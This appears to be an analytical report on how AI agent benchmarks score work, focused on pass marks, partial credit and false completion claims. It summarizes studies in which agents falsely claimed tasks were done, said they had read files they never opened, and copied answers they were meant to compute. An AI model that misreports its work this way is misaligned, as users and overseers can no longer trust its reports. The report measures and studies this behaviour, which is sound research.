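Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, provide the data for measuring how much the pass mark matters. They ran five agents on 108 public tasks from Agents' Last Exam. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all with the same agent software. They then ran four checks on each result:

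- whether the benchmark's own grader gives the same verdict when it runs again on the saved output;
- whether the agent computed its answers or got them some other way;
- whether the agent's completion claim matches the re-graded result;
- whether the score stays in the same band when the agent repeats the task.

For 11 tasks, the grader could not run again offline. The other 97 tasks give 485 runs across the five agents. Added up over the agents, the results of the first check were:

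| Recorded result | Result when the grader ran again | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The same | 270 |
| Partial | Not a verified pass | 165 |
| Pass | Fail | 36 |
| Fail | Pass | 8 |
| No recorded score | Fail | 1 |
| Any | Could not be verified | 5 |

Sediqin and colleagues count the 165 partial runs as contradictions of the recorded score, which makes them about 79% of all 210 contradictions. In these runs, the benchmark and the check computed the same number and differed only in where they set the pass mark. The benchmark gave proportional credit, while the check required a full pass. If these runs counted as agreement, the grader would have reproduced the recorded result in 435 of 485 runs, or about 90%.

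Of the 102 recorded passes, 36 failed in the re-run. The grader gave the same verdict all five times it was run on the same output, so randomness in the grader does not explain these failures. A few may be errors in the re-run, because a fault in the offline setup would also repeat all five times. Some agents that said "Done." and received full credit may therefore not have finished the task.

### Hard and soft false claims

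A program finds completion claims by searching the agent's last message for set patterns of wording. Sediqin and colleagues compare each claim with the re-graded result rather than the recorded score, so that a grading error does not make a true claim look false. If the grader cannot reproduce the failure, they don't count the claim as false.

A language model, GPT-5.5, then reviews every contradicted claim three times, and a majority decides whether to confirm it. The model also classifies each confirmed claim as hard or soft. A claim is hard if the agent reported the work as verified despite a concrete defect, such as a missing file, a failed critical check or a record showing that the work was wrong. Otherwise it is soft. In a typical soft claim, the agent says that all checks pass when its own numbers were already below the required level. Sediqin and colleagues call confirmed claims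 "lies", but they mean only that the report was false, and they did not test whether the agent knew it was false.

| Agent (97 tasks each) | Confirmed false claims | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 26 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| All | 174 | 136 | 38 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made twice as many false claims as Gemini 3.6 Flash when hard and soft claims are counted together, but the same number when only hard claims are counted. More than half of Sonnet's false claims were soft, a kind the other four agents rarely made.

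The labels seem reliable. Human annotators agreed on whether the agent had claimed success in 48 of 50 messages from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in all 50 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The program's F1 score against their labels, which combines missed claims and false alarms and is 1 when perfect, was 0.91 for Sonnet and 0.97 for Sol. The model's decisions on severity scored 0.97 and 0.96. Sediqin and colleagues did not check the labels for the other three agents this way.

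Three newer agents, tested with the same method on the same 97 tasks, made fewer false claims. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 4, Claude Opus 5.5 made 6 and Grok 4.7 made 13. All but one of these false claims were hard.

In the second check, Sediqin and colleagues traced each correct answer to its source. They found that agents produced answers without any traceable computation in 10% to 51% of runs. Among recorded passes, this happened in 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol got full credit, the re-run grader confirmed it, and the agent's completion claim was consistent with the result. But the agent had copied the answer from the task's instructions instead of computing it as the task required. If it had reported "I calculated the value", that claim would have been false despite the full credit.

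### How many false claims the pass mark decides

For a subset of 50 tasks, Sediqin and colleagues published the number of hard false claims in each score band. Each agent has one recorded run per task, for a total of 250:

| Recorded result | Runs | Runs with a hard false claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 84 | 7 | 8% |
| Partial | 92 | 34 | 37% |
| Fail | 74 | 20 | 27% |
| All | 250 | 61 | 24% |

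The partial band contains more than half of the hard false claims. Someone who thinks a partly finished task is close enough to done would exempt these runs, which amounts to moving the pass mark from a perfect score to the bottom of the partial band. Of the 61 claims, 34 would disappear:

| Pass mark | Hard false claims | Share of all 250 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect score | 61 | 24.4% |
| Somewhere within the partial band | between 27 and 61 | 10.8% to 24.4% |
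| The bottom of the partial band | 27 | 10.8% |

The remaining 27 claims are the 20 on failed runs and the 7 on recorded passes. The calculation assumes that the 7 would stay false under a lower pass mark because the re-run grader rejected the work. This is likely but not certain, because Sediqin and colleagues report that the grader gave some recorded passes a 0 but don't list the new score for each one.

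The 61 are also a minimum, because some of the 50 tasks have graders that could not run offline, so no claim on them could be confirmed as false. The published breakdown leaves out soft claims too, which are probably even more sensitive to the pass mark because many come from agents whose own numbers were just below the required level.

The effect is quite different for different agents:

| Agent (50 tasks each) | Pass mark at a perfect score | Pass mark at the bottom of the partial band |
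|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 14 | 8 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 | 3 |

Muse Spark 1.2 ties for the most hard false claims under the strict mark and ties with Claude Opus 5 for the fewest under the lenient one. Its developer would have an obvious reason to prefer the lenient mark. The numbers are small, and a few different runs could change the order, but a published ranking would still show that order.

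When evaluators report false claims as a share of failed runs, moving the pass mark also changes the denominator. Based only on the recorded scores, which leaves out the 7 claims on passes, the strict mark gives 54 false claims among 166 failed runs (32.5%), and the lenient mark gives 20 among 74 (27.0%). Moving from the strict mark to the lenient one reduces the number of false claims by 63% but the rate by only about a sixth, so the rates alone understate how much the pass mark matters.

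These points don't justify the lenient mark. All 34 claims in the partial band are hard, so each time the agent vouched for work that had a concrete defect. Exempting these claims because the rest of the work earned some credit would excuse an agent that said it had checked a file it never delivered. An evaluator who judged the wording of each report would probably still call most of the claims false. The lenient mark is easier to defend for soft claims, where the agent did most of what it reported but fell somewhat short of the required level.

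### Reporting the whole curve

An evaluator can avoid choosing a single mark by reporting the number of false claims at every possible one. For a pass mark m:

F(m) = the number of runs that end with a completion claim and score below m

F(m) never falls as the pass mark m rises. The budget agent's "Done." counts as a false claim only at marks above 0.7. If the curve is steep near the top, many false claims came from runs that were almost finished. If it is already high at a low mark, agents were claiming success on work they had barely begun. Dividing F(m) by the number of runs that score below m gives the share of failed runs that claimed success.

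Drawing the curve takes no extra tests, only each run's score and whether the agent claimed to be done. Sediqin and colleagues publish counts for each band, not for each score, so their data give the curve only at the two ends of the partial band. At a pass mark of 0.85, most of these 34 claims would no longer count as false if agents made most of them on runs that scored 0.9, but all 34 would still be false if the runs scored 0.5.

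When a full curve is impractical, using two pass marks is much better than using one. The first should be a perfect score, because it depends least on anyone's judgment. The second should be a score that the testers consider good enough for the kind of work, and they should choose it before they see the results.

Comparing results at two pass marks can also show that the choice of mark barely matters. Lowering the mark from 0.95 to 0.75 would remove only 14 (11%) of the 124 premature stops that Li and colleagues counted, although some of those stops may have come without a completion claim.

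The scoring formula affects the shape of the curve. Under the formula of Xu and colleagues, unfinished runs always score below 0.5, so a pass mark of 0.8 is exactly as strict as requiring a perfect score. A second pass mark adds information only if unfinished runs can score above it.

Some benchmarks score each run only as a pass or a fail, so there is no pass mark to vary. Sediqin and colleagues repeated their study on one of these, Terminal-Bench 4.0, using public leaderboard runs from five agents on 64 tasks that they could grade again. All 16 contradictions were recorded passes that failed the second grading, and none was about partial credit. They confirmed 78 false claims, 68 of them hard. GPT-5.6 Sol claimed success in 62.7% of its failures and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, in 31.4%. Claude Opus 5 did so in 47.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 25.0%, though the difference between the two Claude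 models could be due to chance.

These rates depend on a pass mark that the benchmark's designers implicitly set by requiring every test to pass. As with Advani's counts, an evaluator would need each test's result to find out how many of the 78 claims were near misses.

### Scores that change on a second attempt

Even with a fixed pass mark, the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Sediqin and colleagues had each of the five agents repeat the 50 tasks five times under the same conditions, leaving out runs that ended early for technical reasons, such as a crashed computer environment. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks had runs that fell in different bands. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most stable and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least.

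The band changed in 69 of the 250 combinations of agent and task. The shares were similar for tasks first recorded as passes (20 of 84), partial successes (28 of 92) and failures (21 of 74). For unstable passes, the repeats scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower on average, depending on the agent, and for unstable failures they scored 0.27 to 0.67 higher. Some of this is inevitable, since repeats can't score above a perfect score or below zero. The changes nearly cancel out when averaged over all tasks, so an agent's overall score can look steady even when many of its individual results are unstable.

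For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 in the recorded run of the medical task in which it copied its answer, and 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0 in five repeats. If it had ended every repeat with "Done.", that claim would have been true three times and false twice, judged by the score alone.

Instability affects any count of false claims based on a single run per task, including the 61 above, because some runs landed in the partial or failing band by chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24 of 87 tasks passed at least once in five attempts, but only 12 passed every time. For the other 12, whether a completion claim would have counted as false depended on which attempt the evaluators recorded. Instability does not affect whether a particular claim is true, because the claim is about the one run whose result the user receives.

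The estimate of instability is uncertain. In a separate set of repeats covering 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 25.3% of them. In a second set of repeats, on 50 of those 87 tasks, it changed band on 46.0%, although a random draw would be expected to give about the same rate as before. Sediqin and colleagues report both figures and say that more repeats would give a tighter estimate. Pass/fail results can also change between repeats. On Terminal-Bench, which has no partial band, 27% to 42% of tasks changed between pass and fail.

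Rounding has a smaller effect of the same kind. Two of the four checks differed slightly in how they rounded scores very close to a band boundary. On the same 97 tasks, Muse Spark 1.2 had 22 passes under one check and 19 under the other. Across all five agents, the totals were 102 and 93 for the same work.

When Sediqin and colleagues required a pass to survive all four checks, only 19 of the 84 recorded passes on the repeated tasks did so (22.6%). With the three newer agents included, 29 of 133 did. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 survived (42.2%), and instability was the main reason for rejection. This combined test is stricter than a completion claim requires, because an agent that says "Done." is not promising to succeed again on the next attempt. The test is better suited to deciding how far to trust an agent than whether a particular message was true.

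An evaluator with repeated runs can include all of them in the curve of false claims, counting each run separately and weighting tasks equally. Runs that happened to land just above or below a pass mark would then matter less. Sediqin and colleagues saved the files from each repeat, so they could apply their check of completion claims to every repeat, but their published counts cover only the recorded runs.

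## Whether agents overclaim less when more of the work is done

Leniency toward the budget agent's "Done." is easier to defend if agents mostly make such claims when they have nearly finished, because even a false "Done." would then usually mean that little is missing. If agents are as likely to write it after a tenth of the work as after nine tenths, a user can infer almost nothing from it about how much work has been done.

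To find out which is true, an evaluator needs a rate. Let c(p) be the share of runs ending at progress p that also end with a completion claim. By Bayes' rule, hearing "Done." changes the odds that a run reached 0.9 and not 0.1 as follows:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × c(0.9) / c(0.1)

If agents write "Done." in 80% of the runs that reach 0.9 and in 20% of those that stop at 0.1, the claim multiplies by four the odds that a run reached 0.9 rather than 0.1. If they write it equally often in both cases, the claim doesn't change the odds. Counting false claims at each level of progress isn't enough to show this difference, because a level where many runs end can have many false claims even if the rate is low. Sediqin and colleagues report a rate for each score band, but their partial band is too wide to show where within it the claims fall.

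### Claims about files that agents had not opened

Smyth and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they know how much of the work each agent did and every run in their study ended when the agent chose to stop. They gave agents five collections of files to review:

| Review | Files | What the agent had to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit | 100 | One page on a billing service's main risks |
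| Infrastructure review | 100 | One page on security problems and what to fix first |
| Release check | 221 | A decision on whether to release a payments service |
| Proof review | 240 | A judgment on whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready |
| Sprint planning | 519 | A list of what a software team must do next, and why |

The instructions also asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. Each collection fits in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model, so those agents could have read everything.

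To measure coverage, a program found the lines in each file that appear nowhere else in the collection. It counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools. This test is generous, since one line of a long file is enough. The program separately calculated the share of these unique lines that the agent had seen.

For every run that left a file unopened, Claude Opus 4.8 then read the agent's final message and saved report and chose one of three labels. The label was "explicit overclaim" if the agent said it had read files it never opened, "omission" if it didn't mention the gap, and "admission" if it disclosed the gap. The model labeled each run eight times, and all eight labels agreed in 91.1% of cases. The labels are therefore consistent, but a human reader might not choose the same ones.

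Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own software: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each review 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. The agent missed at least one file in 774 of them (67.9%).

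| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 52.8% |
| Omission | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admission | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report "misleading" if it either overclaims or omits the unfinished work. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports, at 59.0% of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest, at 96.2%. Overclaims and omissions don't always go together. Grok 4.6 made explicit overclaims in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but left the gap unmentioned in 65.9%, one of the highest rates.

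These counts also limit how much a user can learn from a claim of a complete review. Agents touched every file in 366 runs. Even if they had claimed a complete review in all of those runs, only 366 of 775 such claims (47%) would have been true. Across all runs, agents touched every file 32% of the time.

### Overclaims at every level of coverage

Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of a collection claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so c(p) in the formula above was roughly the same at both ends. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all of them in full. In the release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files and reported reading all 221, "not a sample".

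The Opus 5 agent opened 79% of the files, enough that a lenient evaluator might want to excuse the run. Its report found three of the four defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the release check's files, but missed the fourth, which was in a file the agent never opened. Across all the reviews, agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

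The evidence that the rate of overclaiming stays flat is a chart of individual runs, not a table of rates at each level of coverage. Coverage also varied a lot between the five reviews, so a flat pattern overall could hide a trend within one of them. Results at high coverage are also distorted because a file counts as touched if the agent saw even one line of it. In one proof review, GPT-5.6 Sol saw at least one line of all 240 files but only 57% of the unique lines. It reported that it had read all 240, and the program counted the run as complete. Among all runs that touched every file, 17.8% saw fewer than half of the lines, so a stricter test would probably find more false claims among runs with high file coverage.

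An agent can also skip a file in these reviews without anything going wrong, whereas skipping a step in a programming task may cause a test to fail. Smyth and colleagues developed the reviews by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They warn against applying their rates to agent tasks in general.

### What happened when agents had to share the reading

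Smyth and colleagues then deliberately raised coverage. Six of the models repeated the five reviews, 20 times each, under two conditions. In one, the agent had to hand substantial parts of the work to subagents, further copies of a model working on its behalf. In the other, it had to do everything itself. The program counted a file as touched if the main agent or any subagent had seen one of its unique lines.

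| | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Explicit overclaims among incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Subagents improved the work on every measure. Because fewer reviews were left incomplete, misleading reports also fell, from 46% to about 31% of all 600 runs. But when a review was left incomplete, agents with subagents admitted it less often, in 12 of 195 reports compared with 66 of 342 when agents worked alone.

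These incomplete reviews were also closer to complete. Every complete review covers 100% of the files, so the averages in the table imply that incomplete reviews covered about 77% of the files without subagents and about 92% with them. When the gap was smaller, agents were therefore less likely to disclose it, but also somewhat less likely to make an explicit false claim about it.

One plausible reason is that small gaps are easier to overlook. An agent that chooses to read 74 of 240 proofs knows that it left the rest unread, and Claude Opus 5 said so in one of its honest reports. An agent that coordinates several subagents may see only their summaries and not notice that one skipped a file. The two groups of incomplete reviews also differ in other ways, because subagents completed many of the reviews that a single agent would have left unfinished. The experiment therefore shows that better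 coverage did not stop agents from writing misleading reports, but not that it made them less honest.

### Status reports while the work is going on

Agents can also misjudge progress before they finish. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, repeatedly asked agents how far a task had got and found their answers much less accurate in the middle of tasks than at the end. These figures don't measure whether agents report more truthfully once the work is done.

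The agents had to end certain replies with a tag naming one of four stages: they still needed information, they were ready to act, they had acted but not finished, or they had completed the task. For StageIF, their controlled test, the researchers wrote 12 short scenarios about scheduling and customer support, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. The model received a fixed conversation history up to a checkpoint and had to write the next reply. A program determined the correct stage from the record of which steps had succeeded before it looked at the reply, so the agent's view of its own progress didn't affect the answer key.

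Wang, Wang and Wu tested seven deployments, each consisting of a model and the settings it ran with. These are the results for three of them, as the percentage of checkpoints that met the full standard:

| Deployment | Waiting for the user | Ready to act | One step done | Task finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.2 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7 | 58.2 | 34.5 | 54.4 |

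For six of the seven deployments, accuracy at the finished checkpoint was 29.4 to 89.3 percentage points higher than the average of the three earlier ones. GPT-5.5's gap was only 4.2 points, which could be due to chance. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the largest gap, scoring 97.4% on finished tasks and 8.2% on unfinished ones across all versions of the instructions tested.

### What the accuracy figure counts

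A checkpoint counts as accurate only if the agent did four things:

- It replied in words and did not call a tool.
- It included a stage tag.
- The tag had the required format and was at the end of the reply.
- The tag named the correct stage.

An agent that silently carried on with the next step therefore gets the same score as one that falsely claimed to be finished. In StageIF, most failures were missing tags or tool calls made instead of a reply. Tags with the wrong value accounted for 13.6 percentage points of the failures after the first step and for less than 2 points at each of the other checkpoints. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B included a tag at only 11.5% of unfinished checkpoints, and about seven in ten of those tags met the full standard, so its 8.2% score mostly reflects missing tags.

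Agents could also often name the stage when asked directly. Wang, Wang and Wu took replies in which three deployments had left out the tag and asked for the stage as a separate question. The answers were right 98% of the time, although all of these cases came from the stage where the agent still needed information. The gap of 29.4 to 89.3 points is therefore evidence about how well agents follow a reporting rule in the middle of a task, and only weak evidence about their honesty.

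Wrong tags were more common in their other setting, tau2-bench, the simulated customer service that Advani also used. There, GPT-4.1 named the correct stage at only 5.8% of mid-task checkpoints, and GPT-5.5 at 11.5%. But most of the wrong tags understated the agent's progress. Among the five deployments that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the incorrect but valid tags were for a stage the agent had already passed, and only 10% to 18% marked the task as complete.

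Some newer models reported their progress accurately during the work but understated it at the end. GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task checkpoint, once the researchers had removed extra formatting around its tags, but at only 48.1% of the checkpoints after the task was complete. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed the same pattern less strongly. Whenever one of these three gave the wrong stage for a finished task, it named an earlier one. A study that examines only unfinished work would miss this underclaiming.

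False completion tags became common when Wang, Wang and Wu took checkpoints at which one of two steps was done, removed the tool needed for the other step, and added a note that another system would handle it. The share of replies that called the task complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the amount of work done was the same. An agent might have meant that it had nothing left to do, which would be a reasonable reading of the note, but a user waiting for the second step would still have received a false report. When the researchers put the question again to agents that had wrongly reported completion, all 820 answers repeated the error.

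Two other studies suggest that agents' own estimates of progress are weak evidence. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the progress that small models reported during successful and failed runs. The average difference was less than 2 percentage points before special training and between 6 and 32 points after it, depending on model size. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) studied an agent that worked in repeated cycles and graded itself. It claimed an improvement in every cycle, but most cycles brought no measurable gain.

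### Combinations of progress and claim

The file reviews and the stage tags cover different situations:

| Situation | File reviews | Stage tags |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops early and claims completion | Yes, with the share of files it touched | Only as a premature "completed" tag |
| Agent reports its status during the work | No | Yes, by stage |
| Agent finishes but says that work remains | No | Yes |
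| Agent gets a known fraction of the results right, stops, and claims completion | No | No |

The last row describes the budget agent's situation. File coverage only measures effort, because an agent can open every file and still write a poor review. The four stages are too coarse, because "acted but not finished" covers both an agent with one step left and one with nine. Evidence from other benchmarks doesn't fill this gap. Advani found more false successes on easy tasks than on hard ones, but a task's difficulty doesn't show how much of it an agent completed.

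Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, come closest to filling this gap. Their agents carry out household tasks in a simulated house, such as turning on a lamp or putting an object in a container. An agent sees only what is in front of it and isn't told whether an action worked. It has to end by reporting a status such as "success" or "fail", which a program compares with the state of the house. The program also scores progress at that point from 0 to 1, using measures such as the distance to the target and the state of the relevant objects.

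Ten models each attempted the same 1,000 tasks and made 2,574 false reports of success in total. About 81% of these came at zero progress, when the agent had not moved closer to its target. The share ranged from 65% for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B to 88% for Claude Sonnet 4 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8. False reports at progress above 0.75 were rare or absent for every model.

This looks like the opposite of a cluster of near misses, but the percentages are shares of false reports, not the rates the formula requires. Claude Sonnet 4 issued a report in 91.7% of the tasks where it had not reached the goal. An agent that reports this often will make most of its false claims at whatever level of progress most of its failures occur, which on hard tasks may well be zero. Some of the tasks also consist of little more than one action, such as clicking on a visible object, which leaves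 few ways to be three-quarters finished. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the agents misjudged the situation or used "success" just to end the task.

Still, neither the file reviews nor the household tasks support the assumption that false claims come mainly from agents that had almost finished. An evaluator who wants to excuse near misses has to know how far each run got, which a user can't tell from the message alone. Someone who receives "Done." from an agent like those Smyth and colleagues tested can't infer that most of the work exists.

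The missing rates would be easy to calculate where researchers already record both progress and claims. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, and recorded which subgoals each attempt reached and whether the agent claimed success. GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts and correctly reported failure in 14. Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code, falsely claimed success in 11 of its 41 failed attempts and correctly reported failure in 12. Both agents' remaining failed attempts ended at a limit without a claim. In their main results, Lyu and colleagues compare claims only with overall success or failure, not with the subgoals. To sort the claims by progress, they would first have to rescore each attempt from its final state, because their subgoal measure still gives credit for an object that the robot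 picked up and later dropped.

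## What an average partial score hides about completion claims

An evaluator needs the score and final message of every run to sort completion claims by progress, but benchmarks usually publish averages instead. Two agents can have the same average partial score even if one finishes far more tasks than the other and they describe their unfinished work very differently.

### Three agents with the same average

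Suppose that three invented agents attempt the same 100 tasks and that the testers score them by fractional progress:

- Agent A finishes 40 tasks and reports them as done. It makes no progress on the other 60 and reports that it failed.
- Agent B completes 80% of the work on 50 tasks and ends each one with "Done." It makes no progress on the other 50 and reports that it failed.
- Agent C does exactly the same work as B, but on the 50 partly finished tasks it tells the user what is missing.

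| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fractional progress | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Full completions | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| False completion claims | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Average partial score of Xu and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A user can rely on every "Done." from A but none from B. C leaves as much work undone as B, but its users know where to continue.

The last row shows the effect of TheAgentCompany's bonus for full completion. Half of each score depends on finishing, so B earns only 0.4 on each of its 50 partly finished tasks. The bonus separates A from B, but B and C still get the same score because the formula doesn't score what an agent wrote in its report. Changing the weights would not separate them either, as long as the checkpoints cover only the work.

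### How much an average reveals about completion

Let S be an agent's average score, F the share of tasks it fully completed, and u its average score on the rest. If a fully completed task scores 1, then:

S = F + (1 − F) × u

F is highest when all the unfinished runs score 0, because the whole average then comes from completed tasks and F equals S. It is lowest when every unfinished run gets the highest score that an unfinished run can get, which we can call m. Putting m in place of u and solving for F gives the lower limit:

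(S − m) / (1 − m) ≤ F ≤ S

A negative lower limit is set to 0. With an average of 0.40, agent A is at the top of the range, and agents B and C are at the bottom.

The value of m depends on the scoring rule. In the budget task, the smallest checkpoint is worth 1 point out of 10, so an unfinished run can score up to 0.9. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, an unfinished run always scores below 0.5.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies*, proved a bound of this kind for a robot arm that moves four objects between a basket and a counter. Each object earns 1 if it ends up stably in the right place, 0.8 if the robot lifts it but fails to place it, and 0 if the robot never lifts it. The run's score is the sum of these four values, plus 1 if the robot completes the whole task, divided by 5. An unfinished run gets no bonus, so it can't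 score more than 0.8. If the average score is S, the completion rate is therefore at most S and at least 5S − 4, or at least 0 when 5S − 4 is negative.

A robot that lifts all four objects and fails to place any of them scores 4 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.64. If it did this on every run, its average would be 0.64 and its completion rate would be 0. Another robot could get the same average by completing 64% of its runs and scoring 0 on the others.

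The lower limit on the completion rate could be slightly tighter for this task. A run is complete if all four objects are in place, so an unfinished run has at least one object that earned 0.8 or less, and its score is at most 3.8 / 5 = 0.76. With an average of 0.9, this raises the guaranteed completion rate from 50% to about 58%.

Zhao and colleagues report average scores for their physical robot. Their training method raised the average by 10.3 points when they paired it with one of two programs that choose among the robot's candidate movements. They point out that a higher average score is not the same as a higher completion rate, which can only be calculated from a record of whether each run was complete.

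The bound gives these ranges for two different averages:

| Scoring rule | Highest score for an unfinished run | Completion rate if the average is 0.4 | Completion rate if the average is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional progress, ten equal checkpoints | 0.9 | 0% to 40% | 0% to 90% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.8 | 0% to 40% | 50% to 90% |
| Xu and colleagues | just under 0.5 | 0% to 40% | 80% to 90% |

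A completion bonus therefore makes high averages much more informative. An average below m is possible without any full completions, and most of the averages in this report's harder benchmarks are below m.

### Publishing the completion rate as well

If a benchmark publishes both S and F, a reader can calculate how far the unfinished runs got on average:

u = (S − F) / (1 − F)

For TheAgentCompany, the result has to be doubled because the formula counts only half of an unfinished run's progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average progress on unfinished tasks is 2 × (0.393 − 0.303) / (1 − 0.303), or about 26%. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed more tasks than GPT-4o (11.4% versus 8.6%), but by the same calculation its average progress on unfinished tasks was no higher (17% versus 18%).

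The 26% is still an average over the 122 of 175 tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro left unfinished. The model might have done about a quarter of the work on each, or 80% of the work on 39 and none on the other 83. In the second case it would have resembled B or C, depending on what it told its users.

The raw difference between the two published numbers is harder to interpret because it equals (1 − F) × u, so it can be small just because the agent failed less often. *Act As a Real Researcher* took a fairly small difference for one of its strongest agents as a sign that strong agents either solve a task or meet few of its criteria. But the strongest agents also met the most criteria on the tasks they failed.

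### Average scores and full passes in Bank-World

*Bank-World* publishes enough detail to show the results behind its averages. Four models each attempted 50 banking tasks eight times. In the 25 single-turn tasks, the agent receives one assignment. In the 25 multi-turn tasks, it works with a simulated bank manager who supplies information, approves actions and changes instructions. Each row of the table covers 200 attempts.

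| Tasks | Model | Average score | Full passes | Partial scores | Zero scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 110 (55.0%) | 19 | 71 |
| Single-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 77 (38.5%) | 28 | 95 |
| Single-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 84 (42.0%) | 4 | 112 |
| Single-turn | Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 68 (34.0%) | 11 | 121 |
| Multi-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 88 (44.0%) | 21 | 91 |
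| Multi-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 73 (36.5%) | 31 | 96 |
| Multi-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 85 (42.5%) | 3 | 112 |
| Multi-turn | Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 73 (36.5%) | 13 | 114 |

Gemini has the second-highest average on both sets of tasks, but it comes third on full passes in the single-turn set and ties for last in the multi-turn set. GPT-6.1 Sol fully completed 12 more multi-turn attempts than Gemini, yet its average is 0.07 lower.

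The multi-turn leader also depends on the measure and the grader. When GPT-6.1 Sol, the main grader, scored the attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 led on both average score and full passes. When Opus graded the same attempts, Gemini narrowly led on average score (0.571 against 0.566), while Opus still had the most full passes. The two graders agreed on whether an attempt was a full pass 98.6% of the time. With only 25 tasks, all the multi-turn differences between models could be due to chance.

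Unfinished attempts tend to score either 0 or close to 1, so their average describes few of them. Gemini's 127 unfinished multi-turn attempts averaged about 0.23, but 96 of them scored 0 and the other 31 averaged about 0.94. The same pattern holds for every model, because failing a mandatory requirement sets the score to zero, and an attempt that meets all of those requirements has usually done most of the work. An agent can also make progress and still score 0. In 173 single-turn attempts, the agent made the right main decision but did not complete the required actions, and all of these scored 0.

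One multi-turn task, about a customer's seasonal funding, comes close to the invented example. Gemini averaged 0.922 on it but never fully passed in eight attempts, while Opus averaged 0.856 and fully passed four times. Every Gemini attempt passed all the automatic checks but failed a criterion called "status fidelity", which was worth 5% of the total score. Three attempts also failed a criterion about recording an instruction. The name "status fidelity" suggests that the criterion measures how accurately the agent described the state of the work. If so, Gemini did nearly everything asked of it but misreported the result every time, and lost only 0.05 per attempt for misreporting.

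In another task, the agent had to settle the sale of a truck, pay off the loan and arrange the release of the bank's claim on the title. The claim is released only after the loan is paid off and a colleague signs the release. In one attempt, Grok told the customer that the claim "has been released", although it was still asking the colleague to sign. In another attempt, it wrote that the claim "is being released", which was true.

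GPT-6.1 Sol passed the criterion on the title's status in all eight attempts at this task, more often than any other model. But it averaged 0 because every attempt failed another mandatory requirement, usually about the money or its approval. Opus divided the money correctly in all eight attempts but passed the title criterion in only four, and averaged 0.37. So even when a benchmark checks what agents say, its combined score can hide the results of those checks.

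### Why benchmarks still need partial scores

Publishing only the completion rate would avoid some of these problems but discard useful information, especially on hard tasks. Khanal and colleagues recommend their graded score as the main measure when hardly any model succeeds repeatedly on a task. For example, in *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Mac computers, two versions of the model UI-TARS each completed two of the 140 tasks involving several applications (1.4%). Their average partial scores were 12.9% and 8.9%, and the larger version had met more of the subgoals.

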